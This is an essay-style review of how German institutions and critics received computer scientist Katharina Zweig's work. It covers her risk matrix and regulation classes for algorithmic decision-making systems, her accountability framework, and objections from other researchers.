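# Reception and criticism of Katharina Zweig's views on AI risk and accountability

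## Who Katharina Zweig is and how German institutions and reviewers received her

Katharina Anna Zweig is a German computer scientist who studies how institutions use software to judge people. Since 2012 she has been a professor in the computer science department of the university now called RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau, where she leads the Algorithm Accountability Lab. She also created the university's degree in socioinformatics, the study of software together with the social setting in which people use it. She founded AlgorithmWatch with three others, a non-profit organisation that works to make automated decisions understandable to the public, and has written several books on AI for general readers.

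According to DFG's *Katharina Anna Zweig Wins 2019 Communicator Award* (2019), an announcement by Germany's research foundation, Zweig studied biochemistry and bioinformatics in Tübingen, then worked in Budapest and Heidelberg on the analysis of complex networks. RPTU's *Team*, her lab's staff page, gives her special interest as whether what a computer has calculated matches the way people talk about it. For example, a judge may take a reoffending score for a finding about the defendant, when it is a statistic the software computed from data about many people.

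She mainly studies algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems, software that turns data about a person into a score or category, which someone then uses to decide something about that person. One example is a bank's credit score. She and her colleague Tobias Krafft proposed a risk matrix that sets how strictly the state should check such a system, based on how much harm its errors can do and how easily people can get a second judgement. She also demands that a person answer for every decision in which a machine has a part. She is sceptical about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, and rejects the fear that machines will kill us.

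Accountability, the word in the name of Zweig's lab, means a duty to inform, to justify and to face sanctions. A bank that refuses a loan based on a score would have to tell the applicant that software produced the score, give reasons for relying on it, and bear some penalty if the reliance was improper. Julika Griem, then vice-president of the DFG, used the word less strictly when she praised Zweig in *Laudatio auf die Preisträgerin Professorin Dr. Katharina A. Zweig* (2019). She took the lab's name to mean that people must question algorithms, and the researchers who study them, about their social assumptions and consequences, which leaves out sanctions.

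According to AlgorithmWatch, Zweig founded the organisation with Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat and Matthias Spielkamp, so its praise of her would not be independent. She no longer appears among its shareholders, whom AlgorithmWatch's *On our own behalf* (2024) lists as Spielkamp, Angela Müller and Christina Elmer. Zweig also co-founded Trusted AI GmbH, a start-up that advises clients on AI, according to the author's note in her 2023 book *Die KI war's!* ("It was the AI!"). Such a firm may gain business when the law requires more checking of software, though nobody seems to have accused her of arguing from that interest.

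### Honours

The earliest of the larger honours went to AlgorithmWatch, which Zweig co-founded. On 16 June 2018 the Theodor Heuss Foundation, which honours civic engagement in memory of West Germany's first president, awarded the organisation one of that year's three medals. In its report of the ceremony, AlgorithmWatch (2018) quoted the foundation's chairman, who credited the organisation with trying to make complex data processing comprehensible so that it could come under democratic control. AlgorithmWatch (2018) had earlier announced that the medal was for encouraging a nuanced debate about criteria for developing AI. Neither text mentions Zweig. The DFG later wrote that "the project and its initiators" had won the medal, and Griem listed it among Zweig's own distinctions. She deserves a share of the credit as a founder, but the foundation was judging the organisation's public work.

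Zweig was the sole winner of the 2019 Communicator Award. The DFG and the Stifterverband, an association that funds science and education, give this €50,000 prize to researchers who explain their own and their colleagues' work to the public. A jury of science journalists and communication specialists chose her from 40 applications and nominations. The DFG reported that the jurors praised her well-designed communication strategy, her wide range of formats and audiences, and the nuanced debate she had stimulated about the use of algorithms.

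In her speech at the award ceremony, Griem explained the jury's choice more fully. She singled out AlgorithmWatch's website and events for showing lay people that algorithms already shape decisions about credit, health care and the extension of prison terms. She also praised the socioinformatics degree, which combines computer science with psychology, social research methods, economic models, philosophy and law. In her view, its graduates bring an understanding of technology to their families and workplaces, and so do some science communication themselves.

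In the speech, Griem also corrected a possible misreading of Zweig as an opponent of machine judgement. Zweig often speaks of the *entseelte Entscheidung*, roughly the decision with the soul taken out. Griem expected cultural critics to hear a lament in this, but pointed out that Zweig also has gains in mind, such as fairer verdicts and less wasteful procedures. She recalled Zweig's example of African-American civil rights organisations that had called for machines to take over certain judicial decisions, arguing that overtired juries might judge wrongly. The jury admired Zweig here for unsettling her audience's habits of thought, which does not imply agreement with her regulatory proposals.

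Her most prominent state honour came in 2025. RPTU's *Awarding of the Federal Cross of Merit to Prof. Dr. Zweig* (2025) announced that Federal President Frank-Walter Steinmeier would give her the Cross of Merit on Ribbon at Bellevue Palace in Berlin on 1 October. *Steinmeier presents awards on the Day of German Unity* (2025) reported that all 25 recipients were honoured for outstanding commitment to the values of democracy. Her own department was more specific, citing the degree programme, her widely read books, her advice to political committees and her part in bringing "issues of algorithmic responsibility" to the forefront of public debate. The last reason comes closest to her ideas on accountability, but it credits her with getting people to discuss the issue and does not assess her position on it.

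The socioinformatics course won the Ars Legendi faculty prize for teaching in 2017, and *Auszeichnung für Katharina Zweig* (2022), a press release, announced that Zweig would receive the Abt Jerusalem Prize in Braunschweig that June. Each body that honoured her had some reasons of its own, but these were not entirely separate verdicts, because earlier recognition partly led to later recognition. Griem mentioned the teaching prize and the Heuss Medal in her speech, the DFG cited Zweig's seats on political committees as part of her communication work, and RPTU cited the Communicator Award and the Abt Jerusalem Prize.

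### Expert appointments

In September 2018 Zweig joined the Bundestag's inquiry commission on artificial intelligence, which brought members of parliament and outside experts together to prepare recommendations. Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018) described its task as helping society to use the opportunities of AI while limiting the risks. The commission had 19 politicians and 19 experts, according to *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor*, in which the Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion) presented the experts it had picked.

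The Social Democrats had their own experts to present because a parliamentary group nominates each expert on an inquiry commission. Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist who had sat on an earlier commission, explained this rule in a discussion printed in the journal of FIfF, a German association of socially engaged computer scientists. When she raised it with Aljoscha Burchardt, a language-technology researcher on the AI commission, he replied that the liberal FDP had proposed him, but that he belonged to no party and sat there as a scientist answerable to himself.

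The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), which lists the members of the commission's six project groups, puts Zweig under Die Linke, the Left party. She was a deputy member of the groups on AI and the state and on AI and the media. Together with Kurz's explanation, this makes it very likely that Die Linke nominated her. A nomination means that one group of politicians thought her knowledge useful and perhaps liked her general outlook. It does not make her a member or supporter of the party, as Burchardt's case shows, or commit the other groups in parliament to anything she proposed.

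Her seat on the commission let Zweig speak on her own subject at a partly public session on 10 February 2020, which covered bias, risk classes and the control of algorithms. The agenda (Bundestag, 2020) lists her first, followed by Roberto Zicari of Z-Inspection, an initiative for assessing AI systems; Rebekka Weiss of Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association; and Spielkamp for AlgorithmWatch. Two of the first four speakers, Zweig and Spielkamp, were founders of AlgorithmWatch, though industry was also represented. The commission was collecting views at this stage, and a place on the agenda did not imply that it approved of a speaker's views.

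The commission presented its report of about 800 pages in October 2020. René Röspel, who spoke for the Social Democrats on AI, wrote in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* that the commission's 38 members had debated, analysed and sometimes argued for two years. Because Zweig was one of many members, only a comparison of her proposals with the commission's wording could show which passages reflect her thinking.

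Abroad, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists Zweig as a member of its Expert Group on AI Futures in a short profile, *Katharina Zweig*. The profile gives no date or reason for the appointment and carries the usual disclaimer that opinions on the site belong to their authors. Zweig is sceptical about superintelligence, and the OECD evidently did not regard this as a disqualification for a group concerned with the future of AI. Her membership does not show whether her colleagues there share her scepticism.

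### Her books and their readers

Zweig's first popular book on AI, *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* ("An algorithm has no sense of tact", 2019), opens with a chapter on robot judges with poor judgement, then teaches readers the basics of computer science. MIT Press published Noah Harley's English translation, *Awkward intelligence*, in 2022. *Die KI war's!* appeared in 2023 and a book on language models in 2025. The German publisher calls the 2019 book a *Spiegel* bestseller, and *Prof. Dr. Katharina Anna Zweig*, a promotional profile from London Speaker Bureau, which offers her as a speaker, claims bestseller status for three of her books.

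Sales of the books are easier to document than critical judgement, because signed reviews that test their arguments are hard to find. Digital-rights groups seem to have published little about Zweig's work beyond naming her as a founder of AlgorithmWatch. One outside notice of the English book, on TeachOnline.ca, recommends it to university administrators and policy-makers. The unsigned notice repeats her finding that AI is often little better than guesswork at predicting who will reoffend, and extends the worry to colleges that use software to choose applicants by their chances of finishing a degree. It calls the book "a fun read with some real insights and challenges", but raises no reservations and does not check her evidence.

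In *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?* ("Does the AI know that it knows nothing?"), Zweig (2025) moves from ADM systems to chatbots, and so closer to the dispute about superintelligence. The book starts with an experiment at home. Over the Christmas holidays of 2022, she had ChatGPT draft a thank-you letter from her daughter to the girl's godmother. The draft used the formal German *Sie*, which no child would use to a godmother, so Zweig asked for the familiar *du*. That change affects pronouns and verbs throughout a text, and she doubted the software could manage it, but it made no mistake. If a person had done this, she would have said that they had understood her, and she asks whether she should say the same of the machine.

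Zweig describes two camps of experts. A smaller one considers language models "stochastic parrots" that repeat statistical patterns, while a clearly larger one sees the first signs of thought in them. Her own view lies between the two. She holds that no language model fully understands, summarises, compares or judges in the human sense, but that models do parts of each. To mark the difference, she puts a tilde, the scientist's sign for "approximately", before the verb, as in "the computer ~understands". She calls a demonstration in which ChatGPT helped a blind man hail an available taxi extremely impressive.

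Her practical advice is much firmer than this middle position. She strongly warns readers not to give their credit card details to an AI agent, software that acts on a user's behalf, to book a trip. She argues that an agent deserves trust only if it can understand the user and think about the task. That argument is open to doubt, because people rely on many tools that understand nothing, provided the tools have a good record and someone can undo their errors. The case against agents therefore seems to need evidence about how often they fail and how much harm results. The book also went on sale in September 2025, before agents that shop and send email became ordinary consumer products.

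The frankest reservation about the book comes from Zweig herself, and few popular authors are so candid. She tells readers that she is not an expert in some of the neighbouring fields she draws on, including linguistics, semantics and cognition, and that she has surely not covered all the research there. She chose the models, studies and findings that formed a coherent picture for her, and she asks specialists to forgive the broad strokes. But choosing findings because they fit together is a risky way to settle a contested question, since a critic would want to see the studies that do not fit. The question of what it takes to understand something also belongs to the fields in which she claims no expertise.

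## The risk matrix, its uptake and the objections to it

Zweig's most detailed proposal in her own field, ADM systems, is the risk matrix. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, commissioned *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (Krafft and Zweig 2019), a report on how to make automated decisions about consumers transparent and open to checking. Krafft and Zweig argued that close supervision of every ADM system would tie up staff in government and companies and hold back useful products. They therefore wanted to match the checks to the risk, and to limit each level of duty to as few systems as possible.

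They grade the use of a system in its social setting, because studying the software alone reveals little about the danger. Airline seating is one of their examples. In a passenger survey, 35% of Ryanair customers who would not pay extra for a seat sat apart from their group, against an average of 18% across airlines. For each traveller this is an annoyance, but the Royal Aeronautical Society found that separated families move towards each other in an evacuation, sometimes against the flow, which can badly delay everyone's escape.

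### The two axes

The horizontal axis of the matrix measures harm potential, the damage that wrong decisions could do. Krafft and Zweig define it in words as the harm to all individuals added together, plus any further harm to society as a whole. As a formula:

H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ + S

Here h₁ to hₙ are the harms to each of n people, and S is the harm to society beyond that sum. They call S "superlinear", which means it can grow faster than the number of mistakes. S makes up most of the harm from upload filters, which screen posts for breaches of copyright. A user who loses one comment to a faulty filter suffers little, but error-prone filters on nearly every platform could censor public debate. For credit scores, both the individual harms and S matter. A wrong score can prevent a family from buying the house it planned, while a whole system of bad scores either drives banks out of lending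 or wastes economic opportunities.

The vertical axis measures re-evaluation, the chance of getting a second judgement. A shopper who dislikes one store's recommendations can go to another store with different software. A taxpayer cannot go to another tax office, but can object to an automated assessment and have an official review it. Both competition and appeal can therefore lower the risk. Krafft and Zweig want a human to do the second assessment in important cases.

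Krafft and Zweig place clothing advertisements in the safest corner of the matrix, because a bad suggestion does almost no harm and the customer can easily shop elsewhere. They place China's planned citizen score in the most dangerous corner. As they understood the plans, China would introduce the score from 2020 and combine data on debts, social contacts, offences and movements into one number. A low number could bar someone from foreign travel or certain jobs, and because the state would be the only provider, people could not get a second judgement elsewhere. China never introduced a single national score of this kind. Some cities tried local points schemes, while the national programme came to consist mainly of records on companies and blacklists, for example of people who ignore court judgments.

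### The five regulation classes

Krafft and Zweig divide the matrix into five regulation classes, numbered 0 to 4, and each class keeps the duties of the classes below it and adds its own. They illustrate the classes with recommendation systems, software that selects items a person may want, to show that one technique can fall almost anywhere on the matrix.

A system that shows clothing advertisements falls into class 0, which requires no transparency measures or permanent checks. It is investigated only if somebody suspects a problem, for instance that it shows one group more expensive goods than another. Investigators would then compare the average prices and test whether the difference could be due to chance. If they found real harm, the system might move up a class.

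The operator of a class 1 system must state the quality measure used, the system's score on it and the learning method, and describe who makes the final decision and how the software's output is used in it. It must also provide an interface for black-box analysis, which means testing the system by comparing inputs and outputs without seeing how it works inside. As a rule of thumb, any system used in a social decision process that has to meet legal requirements belongs in class 1 or higher. Krafft and Zweig put Google's search engine in class 1 as far as filter bubbles are concerned, because a 2017 project in which more than 4,000 people donated their search results found hardly any personalisation. If the results were more personalised, the search engine would need closer checks.

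Personalised job advertisements belong in class 2 because the software might show some jobs only to young people. In this class, the operator must disclose which characteristics of people the system uses and where the data come from. Inspectors can then look for forbidden characteristics and proxies, such as drugstore purchases that reveal a customer's sex. They must also receive enough of the system's results to recalculate its quality themselves.

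Class 3 covers cases like the targeting of election advertisements, where a skewed selection could favour one party. Inspectors get the training data itself, and either the settings they need to repeat the training or a certified copy of the program code. Krafft and Zweig know that code alone may explain little. When France published its tax software in 2017, it had over 17,000 variables and was written in a home-made programming language, and outsiders had to build the tool needed to run it. Class 3 systems that learn from data may therefore use only explainable methods, such as simple regressions or single decision trees. Neural networks did not qualify in 2019. A strict reading of the rule would also exclude today's language models from class 3 uses, unless researchers could explain the models' individual decisions well enough.

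Class 4 is headed "no ADM systems", but an operator may still use a learning system there if it can prove a large enough overall benefit. Krafft and Zweig called for new democratic procedures to decide what belongs in this class, because they did not want experts alone to do so. They left open who should decide and what training and information those people would need.

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the rater. Suppose a credit score misjudges 5% of 100,000 applicants, and each mistake costs the applicant €200 in extra interest. The individual harm is:

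0.05 × 100,000 × €200 = €1,000,000

One rater thinks the damage ends there, sets S at zero and chooses class 1. A second rater notices that most of the 5,000 victims live in the same few districts, expects local businesses to fail for lack of credit, and chooses class 2 or 3. Both have calculated correctly, but the matrix can't settle their disagreement because Krafft and Zweig give no unit for S, no method of estimating it and no thresholds between the classes.

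### Uptake

The best-documented uptake came from vzbv, the federation that had commissioned the report. Its position paper *Algorithmenkontrolle* (May 2019) cites Krafft and Zweig for the regulation classes and their graduated duties, the black-box interface, access to training data and the recalculation of quality measures. It in effect leaves out their risk matrix, however, and takes its risk criteria from the jurist Mario Martini, who had written a second report for the federation, and from Kilian Vieth and Ben Wagner. Those criteria include the operator's power, the number of people affected and how far consumers depend on the system for access to a service.

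It also wanted more control than Krafft and Zweig did. It wanted authorities to be able to inspect any socially relevant system in full at any time, and systems in especially sensitive fields such as health to need approval before they reach the market. Since vzbv had paid for the report, its use of the classes is weaker evidence of their appeal than an outsider's would be.

Researchers with no such tie have cited the scheme too. Folberth, Jahnel and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling problems, harvesting benefits*, reviewed 73 journal articles on regulating AI. One of their two examples of risk-based proposals is a 2020 article in which Krafft and Zweig, with the political scientist Pascal König, presented their framework to English-speaking readers. They also cite it among the articles proposing bans and among those calling for disclosure of technical details such as training data. The reviewers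 evidently saw the scheme as a typical risk-based proposal, but they did not test whether it works.

Their other example was Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government. According to Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, the commission recommended in October 2019 that the state sort algorithms into five levels by their potential for harm, with a complete or partial ban at the fifth. This closely resembles Krafft and Zweig's scheme of nine months earlier, but the resemblance does not prove influence. The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* (2021) explains that the commission combined the severity of damage with its probability, whereas Krafft and Zweig combine harm with the chance of a second judgement. Graded regulation was also already being discussed. For the idea of classes, vzbv cites a 2018 article by the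 jurist Thomas Wischmeyer alongside Krafft and Zweig's report.

The same caution applies to the 2020 report of the Bundestag's inquiry commission, on which Zweig sat. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) lists the report among the studies that stress the risks of AI to fundamental rights, but many experts shared that concern without using Zweig's matrix.

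The largest scheme of this kind is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. Orwat and colleagues describe four tiers in the proposal. The first banned some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring. The second required providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, document their systems and arrange for human oversight. The third required that people be informed about bots and deepfakes, and the fourth left everything else to voluntary codes. Like Krafft and Zweig's matrix, the Act matches duties to risk and puts social scoring at the top. But it assigns uses to tiers mainly through lists, without a second axis. It includes something like re-evaluation only in the criteria for extending the high-risk list, which require the Commission to consider whether people can opt out of a result and how easily it can be reversed.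 Here too, the similarities do not establish that anyone borrowed from her.

### Whose judgement sets the class

Krafft and Zweig concede that where a system is placed depends on the rater's standpoint. The Chinese government, they write, would put the citizen score much further to the left, because it would see the benefit to society as far outweighing the damage. Yet they define harm potential as the harm of wrong decisions, and here they let a rater subtract benefits from it. Their own worry about the citizen score also hardly depends on mistakes, since a state that measured every citizen's obedience perfectly would be at least as frightening.

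Krafft and Zweig's remedy is a workshop in which all the important parties place a system in the matrix together and end up largely in agreement. For a first series of workshops, they suggest inviting consumer advocates, social media companies, start-ups, politicians and legal scholars. Such a meeting could clear up disagreements about facts. In the credit example, the second rater could show the first where the victims live. It is less likely to settle how much a struggling district matters compared with cheaper loans for everyone else, and the answer may depend on who is invited. The list leaves out people who have been refused credit, though consumer advocates may speak for them. Krafft and Zweig also do not say what happens if the group remains divided. They were open about how early the proposal was, and their most urgent recommendation was to test whether the matrix is useful.

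Orwat and colleagues, who mostly work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, go further. They argue that ranking risks involves value judgements from the start, and that combining the risks into one score or category hides those judgements behind an appearance of objectivity. Somebody has to decide which rights count, how much weight each one gets, how much risk is acceptable and which kind of mistake is worse. Doctors usually try hardest not to miss an illness, while criminal courts try hardest not to convict the innocent, so no single error rate suits both. They also think some rights, above all human dignity, should not be traded against other goods at all.

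They criticize the AI Act as the Commission proposed it, especially for leaving many of these choices to companies and private standards bodies. The same five researchers wrote the literature review that cites Krafft, Zweig and König, so they knew of the scheme but directed their criticism at the Act instead. Much of that criticism also applies to the matrix. In the credit example, 5,000 people lose €200 each. If ten people lost €100,000 each instead, the total would still be €1 million, but most of us would find that far worse. The exception in class 4 is also open to criticism, because it would let a large enough benefit justify a system that violates someone's dignity.

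The matrix can be partly defended, because Krafft and Zweig do not leave the decision to companies and their workshop at least reveals disagreements about value that a score alone would hide. The Karlsruhe researchers would presumably ask for more than a workshop, since they want parliaments and public debate to settle such questions before anyone classifies systems. They also mention the alternative of replacing grading with rules and rights that apply to every system, whatever its risk. This would protect people harmed by a faulty "low-risk" system, but it would impose the administrative burden that Krafft and Zweig set out to avoid.

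### Whether opacity needs its own axis

The Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on the digital society, published a rival matrix by the lawyer Ferdinand Müller and the computer scientists Martin Schüßler and Elsa Kirchner. One axis covers risks from the field of application, such as a threat to someone's liberty. The other covers risks from the system itself: biased results, opacity, and the added uncertainty of software that keeps learning while in use. The proposal responds to the Data Ethics Commission's pyramid, so it is not a criticism of Krafft and Zweig, but it raises the question of why Krafft and Zweig's axes leave out opacity.

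Müller and colleagues compare a dating app with COMPAS, a program that US judges have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. A dating app may be very hard to understand and still rank as low-risk, because people use it voluntarily and need not fear physical or financial damage. COMPAS ranks as high-risk on both axes. It uses 137 parameters, and in 2016 researchers showed that it overestimated the risk for people of colour. Other researchers found that a version with fewer parameters was less distorted and easier to understand. Such a redesign could, in theory, move the program from red to yellow on the Weizenbaum Institute's matrix.

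Krafft and Zweig address opacity after placing a system on their matrix. A neural network and a short decision tree that predict reoffending would start in the same place if their mistakes did equal harm and defendants had equal rights of appeal. If they fell in class 3, the rules would then forbid the network. This gives firm protection where the stakes are high, but an operator in a lower class gains little by choosing a clearer model, a choice the Weizenbaum design rewards directly. However, opacity already affects re-evaluation to some extent, because a defendant who cannot learn the reasons for a score will struggle to contest it. A third axis might therefore count the same defect twice. It seems simpler to require anyone who rates a system's re-evaluation to ask whether people can understand a decision well enough to appeal.

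### The bottom of the scale

Before the matrix appeared, the German Informatics Society had demanded that operators register every ADM system with a supervisory body. It did so in a 2018 study for the government's advisory council on consumer affairs. The vzbv credits this study to the society's legal informatics group. Krafft and Zweig replied that they saw no general need for registration in class 0, but were willing to consider making it compulsory from class 3 upwards, where a system could do extensive damage to society.

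The case for wider registration is stronger than this reply allows. Class 0 relies on somebody becoming suspicious, but a customer sees only her own advertisements and cannot tell that other people are seeing cheaper goods. Orwat and colleagues argue more generally that personalisation makes it hard for people to compare their treatment with that of others, and so to detect discrimination. A system also has to be classified before anyone can exempt it, and without a register the operator may be the only one who knows that it exists. vzbv saw a related danger that an application listed as harmless might be put to a different use and stay on the list.

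A full audit of every clothing shop would be absurd, but registration could require only a short form. The Swiss group Digitale Gesellschaft offers another option. In *Positionspapier zur Regulierung von automatisierten Entscheidungssystemen*, Sommer, Lünenburger and colleagues (2024) would let operators classify their own systems and face fines linked to turnover for misclassifying them. Their bibliography lists the Data Ethics Commission but not Krafft and Zweig, so this is another parallel scheme.

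Industry, by contrast, feared overregulation. In its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), the trade association Bitkom complained that the commission ascribed a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine. It warned that general regulation on this basis would create useless bureaucracy and could undermine the government's own strategy for promoting AI. Bitkom was responding to the commission's five-level scheme, which is similar to Zweig's, but its complaint has little force against hers. Krafft and Zweig also fear overregulation and included class 0 for that reason. Their matrix would not cover a drinks machine at all, because such a machine makes no judgement about a person. Companies would have better grounds to object to class 3, which would require them to open their training data to inspectors and give up neural networks even where these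 made fewer mistakes.

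## Must a person answer for every machine decision?

The risk matrix sets how closely someone must check a system, but not who must explain a decision to the person it affects. In 2020, Krafft, Zweig and König addressed this question in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* with the principal-agent model, which economists use to study delegated work. In this model, a principal, such as a company's owner, relies on an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the work and may pursue other aims.

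Krafft and colleagues apply the model to credit scoring by making the loan applicant the principal. An obvious alternative would be to make the bank the principal and the software its agent. The applicant never asked to be scored and has no right to a good score, but she can legitimately expect that her sex or ethnic origin will not count against her. Krafft and colleagues use "agency loss" to mean the gap between what the system does and what she may legitimately expect of it. This gap can arise because she does not know the system's aims, what information it uses or what it does with her data.

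Strictly speaking, they write, the agent is the system together with the people who commission, design and implement it, but for simplicity they call the system itself the agent. This obscures a problem, because a sanction has to fall on somebody and a program cannot pay a fine as a bank can. The framework does not divide the blame between the bank, its clerk and the firm that wrote the software.

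The framework also does not settle whose expectations are legitimate when people want opposite things, so it leaves the same disputes about values unresolved as the matrix does. Krafft and colleagues concede that an audit can show whether a system meets a standard but not what the standard should be.

### The four mechanisms

The framework has four ways of keeping the agent in check, each more demanding than the one before. The least demanding is market accountability. For example, a clothing service lets software pick a batch of clothes, and the customer keeps what she likes and returns the rest at little or no cost. She can judge the result herself and switch to a rival. Nobody has to explain anything to her, so the only sanction is lost business.

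Outcome accountability concerns a system's results over many cases, which no single user can see. Inspectors receive general information about the system and test it from outside through black-box analysis. The 2017 study used to place Google in class 1 of the matrix, described below, shows how this works.

Objective-based accountability means examining what a system is built to achieve. If a company uses software to select job applicants, inspectors can look at the training data and test whether the software meets a chosen standard of fairness. Krafft and colleagues point out that nobody can do this with a human recruiter, whose true motives stay hidden.

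Process accountability is the most extensive form. Software that looks for breast cancer in scans can miss a fatal tumour or raise a false alarm that leads to an unnecessary mastectomy. Auditors therefore examine where the data came from, how the system learned and how its makers measured its quality, and they must be able to trace individual results afterwards. The authors compare this auditing to the testing of aircraft autopilots.

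None of the four mechanisms requires a human to make each decision. In the framework, full automation is one of several factors that raise the risk, because it removes a final human check.

### The Google data donation

Before Germany's federal election in September 2017, many people feared that search engines were putting voters in "filter bubbles", where each person sees only news that confirms their views. In *What did you see?*, Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018) tested whether Google was doing this, on behalf of six of Germany's state media authorities. Volunteers installed a browser plug-in that searched Google and Google News every four hours for 16 names of parties and leading politicians, then sent the first page of results to the researchers.

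People installed the plug-in 4,384 times, but the analysis covers far fewer donors. An early version for Firefox gave all its users the same ID, so the researchers discarded its data, which made up 34% of the links from ordinary searches. Further cleaning left about 303,000 result lists from 1,705 users of the ordinary search, collected over 27 days.

They then compared pairs of donors who had searched for the same name at the same time. The average number of links in a list, minus the average number that two donors shared, gives what they call the scope for personalisation. For Angela Merkel and for the CSU, the Bavarian conservative party, the sums are:

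Merkel: 9.02 − 7.88 = 1.14 links

CSU: 9.00 − 5.31 = 3.69 links

On average, only one or two links differed for each of the nine politicians, and two to almost four for the parties. These differences need not come from personal profiles, since Google also selects results by region and many of the links led to parties' local branches. The researchers concluded that, on average, donors saw essentially the same information about the politicians. But averages can hide small groups, and in searches for the far-right AfD, about 10% of pairs shared only two links.

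The donors had also selected themselves, mostly after reading about the project on Spiegel Online or hearing of it from the project's partners. If Google personalised heavily for people who get all their news from fringe websites, but few of them installed the plug-in, the averages would hardly change. Krafft and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not be representative and assume that a representative one would show much the same degree of personalisation. That is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it. The data also do not cover other search terms, smartphone apps or social media.

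The project showed that outsiders can check a powerful system without the company's help. But it worked because a search engine displays its results on an ordinary web page. The researchers considered social media more vulnerable to filter bubbles but could not run the same test there, because the platforms offered no adequate interface. Outcome accountability therefore often depends on a legal duty to provide such an interface.

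### Her public argument

Zweig's advice to the public is stricter than the framework. In mid-November 2025 she spoke at a public event in Heilbronn on whether machines are the better decision-makers. TUM Campus Heilbronn's *Humans Still Call the Shots*, a report by one of the hosts, gives her reasons. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. Machine decisions are unreliable, because it is often impossible to understand how they came about.
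2. The machine is only technology, and "there's no entity behind it".
3. A person must therefore stand behind the machine and take responsibility.
4. So AI should never make decisions, predict risks or evaluate school essays.

The word "never" comes from the host's summary and may be blunter than what she said.

The first step treats being untraceable and being unreliable as the same fault. An untraceable system can still be reliable, if enough tests show that it seldom errs. Some methods are also much easier to trace than others. This supports keeping opaque systems out of the most serious decisions, as class 3 of the matrix does, but it doesn't support a rule against all machine decisions.

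The second step is sound as far as accountability goes, since a program cannot pay compensation or lose its job. But it does not follow that an individual must answer. A bank is a legal entity, so a court can make it pay for a wrongful refusal even if no employee opened the file, and the applicant may value that payment more than a clerk's apology.

A company's liability does not give the person affected anyone to talk to, though, and Zweig has a good example of this. She once posed as a customer and complained to a chatbot, which asked for an American phone number. When she explained that she was from Europe and that numbers are different there, it told her to give the last ten digits. A person could have dealt with the exception at once. This is a strong reason to let people reach a human when something goes wrong, but a weaker reason to have a human make every decision.

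### When the human only follows the machine

The third step assumes that a responsible person will exercise judgement. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, collect evidence that people often don't. People who work with a decision aid tend to accept its wrong advice without looking for further information, a habit called automation bias. They also become complacent, meaning they stop monitoring a system that seems to work. In one laboratory experiment cited in the paper, participants used a fault-diagnosis aid that had worked well before it began to give bad advice, and all of them were complacent to some extent. Another experiment suggests that people find it easier to shift blame onto an algorithm than onto another person.

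Human checks can work. The paper also describes call workers who screened reports of possible child abuse with a tool that sometimes showed wrong scores by accident. The scores influenced the workers, but they made reasonable choices about which ones to overrule. Other research in the paper found that people examine a case more thoroughly when they expect to answer for the result, which supports Zweig's demand.

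Whether a person can answer for a decision made with software depends largely on their working conditions. A clerk who decides 20 loan applications in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. If the bank introduces a score and raises the target to 120, she has four minutes, and she will probably sign whatever the software suggests. Adensamer and colleagues argue that such an employee cannot bear the responsibility, because responsibility must not exceed the power to decide. It should lie with those in the organisation who chose the system and can change or stop it. If nobody assigns it, a "responsibility vacuum" results, and the applicant cannot find out who decided her case.

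They also criticise *Wo Maschinen irren können* ("Where machines can err"), a 2018 working paper that Zweig wrote with Sarah Fischer and Konrad Lischka for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They praise its attention to the people who use such systems and its idea of an instruction leaflet that lists an algorithm's known "side effects". The working paper divides the use of a system into five phases, each with its own area of responsibility. However, they think it neglects how introducing a system shifts responsibility and says little about who is responsible where two phases meet.

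The objection is fair, and the 2020 framework does not remove it, because it treats the software and everyone behind it as a single agent. But the critics agree with Zweig that a person should answer, and add that this person needs the knowledge, time and authority to say no. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2022), a shortened German version, omits the detailed criticism and only lists the working paper among studies that discuss responsibility but mostly do not look closely at how organisations divide it.

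Their practical remedy is an online tool called VerA, developed with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. An organisation enters who chose the system, who uses it, who bears the consequences of errors and who may switch it off. VerA flags mismatches, such as a clerk who must answer for mistakes but has no power to correct them. The pandemic prevented trials in real organisations, so its practical value was still unproven when they wrote.

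### Martini's legal controls

The legal questions are what duties the operator has and what happens if it breaks them. Martini's *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* (2019), the second report for the consumer federation vzbv, covers controls for every stage of a system's life. Some apply before use, such as a published impact assessment and, in sensitive fields, an official check. While the system runs, the operator has to manage its risks and name a responsible person, and authorities can inspect it. The controls that apply afterwards are the duty to give reasons, liability, rules on the burden of proof in court, and lawsuits by consumer associations.

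Martini and Zweig agree on much, including test interfaces for outsiders and duties that increase with the danger. Both also want a responsible person, but Martini makes naming one a duty of the operator, alongside risk management. Zweig's demand is more personal and easier to understand. Martini's controls would probably help the applicant more, because they also cover what she can do in court if the responsible person does a poor job.

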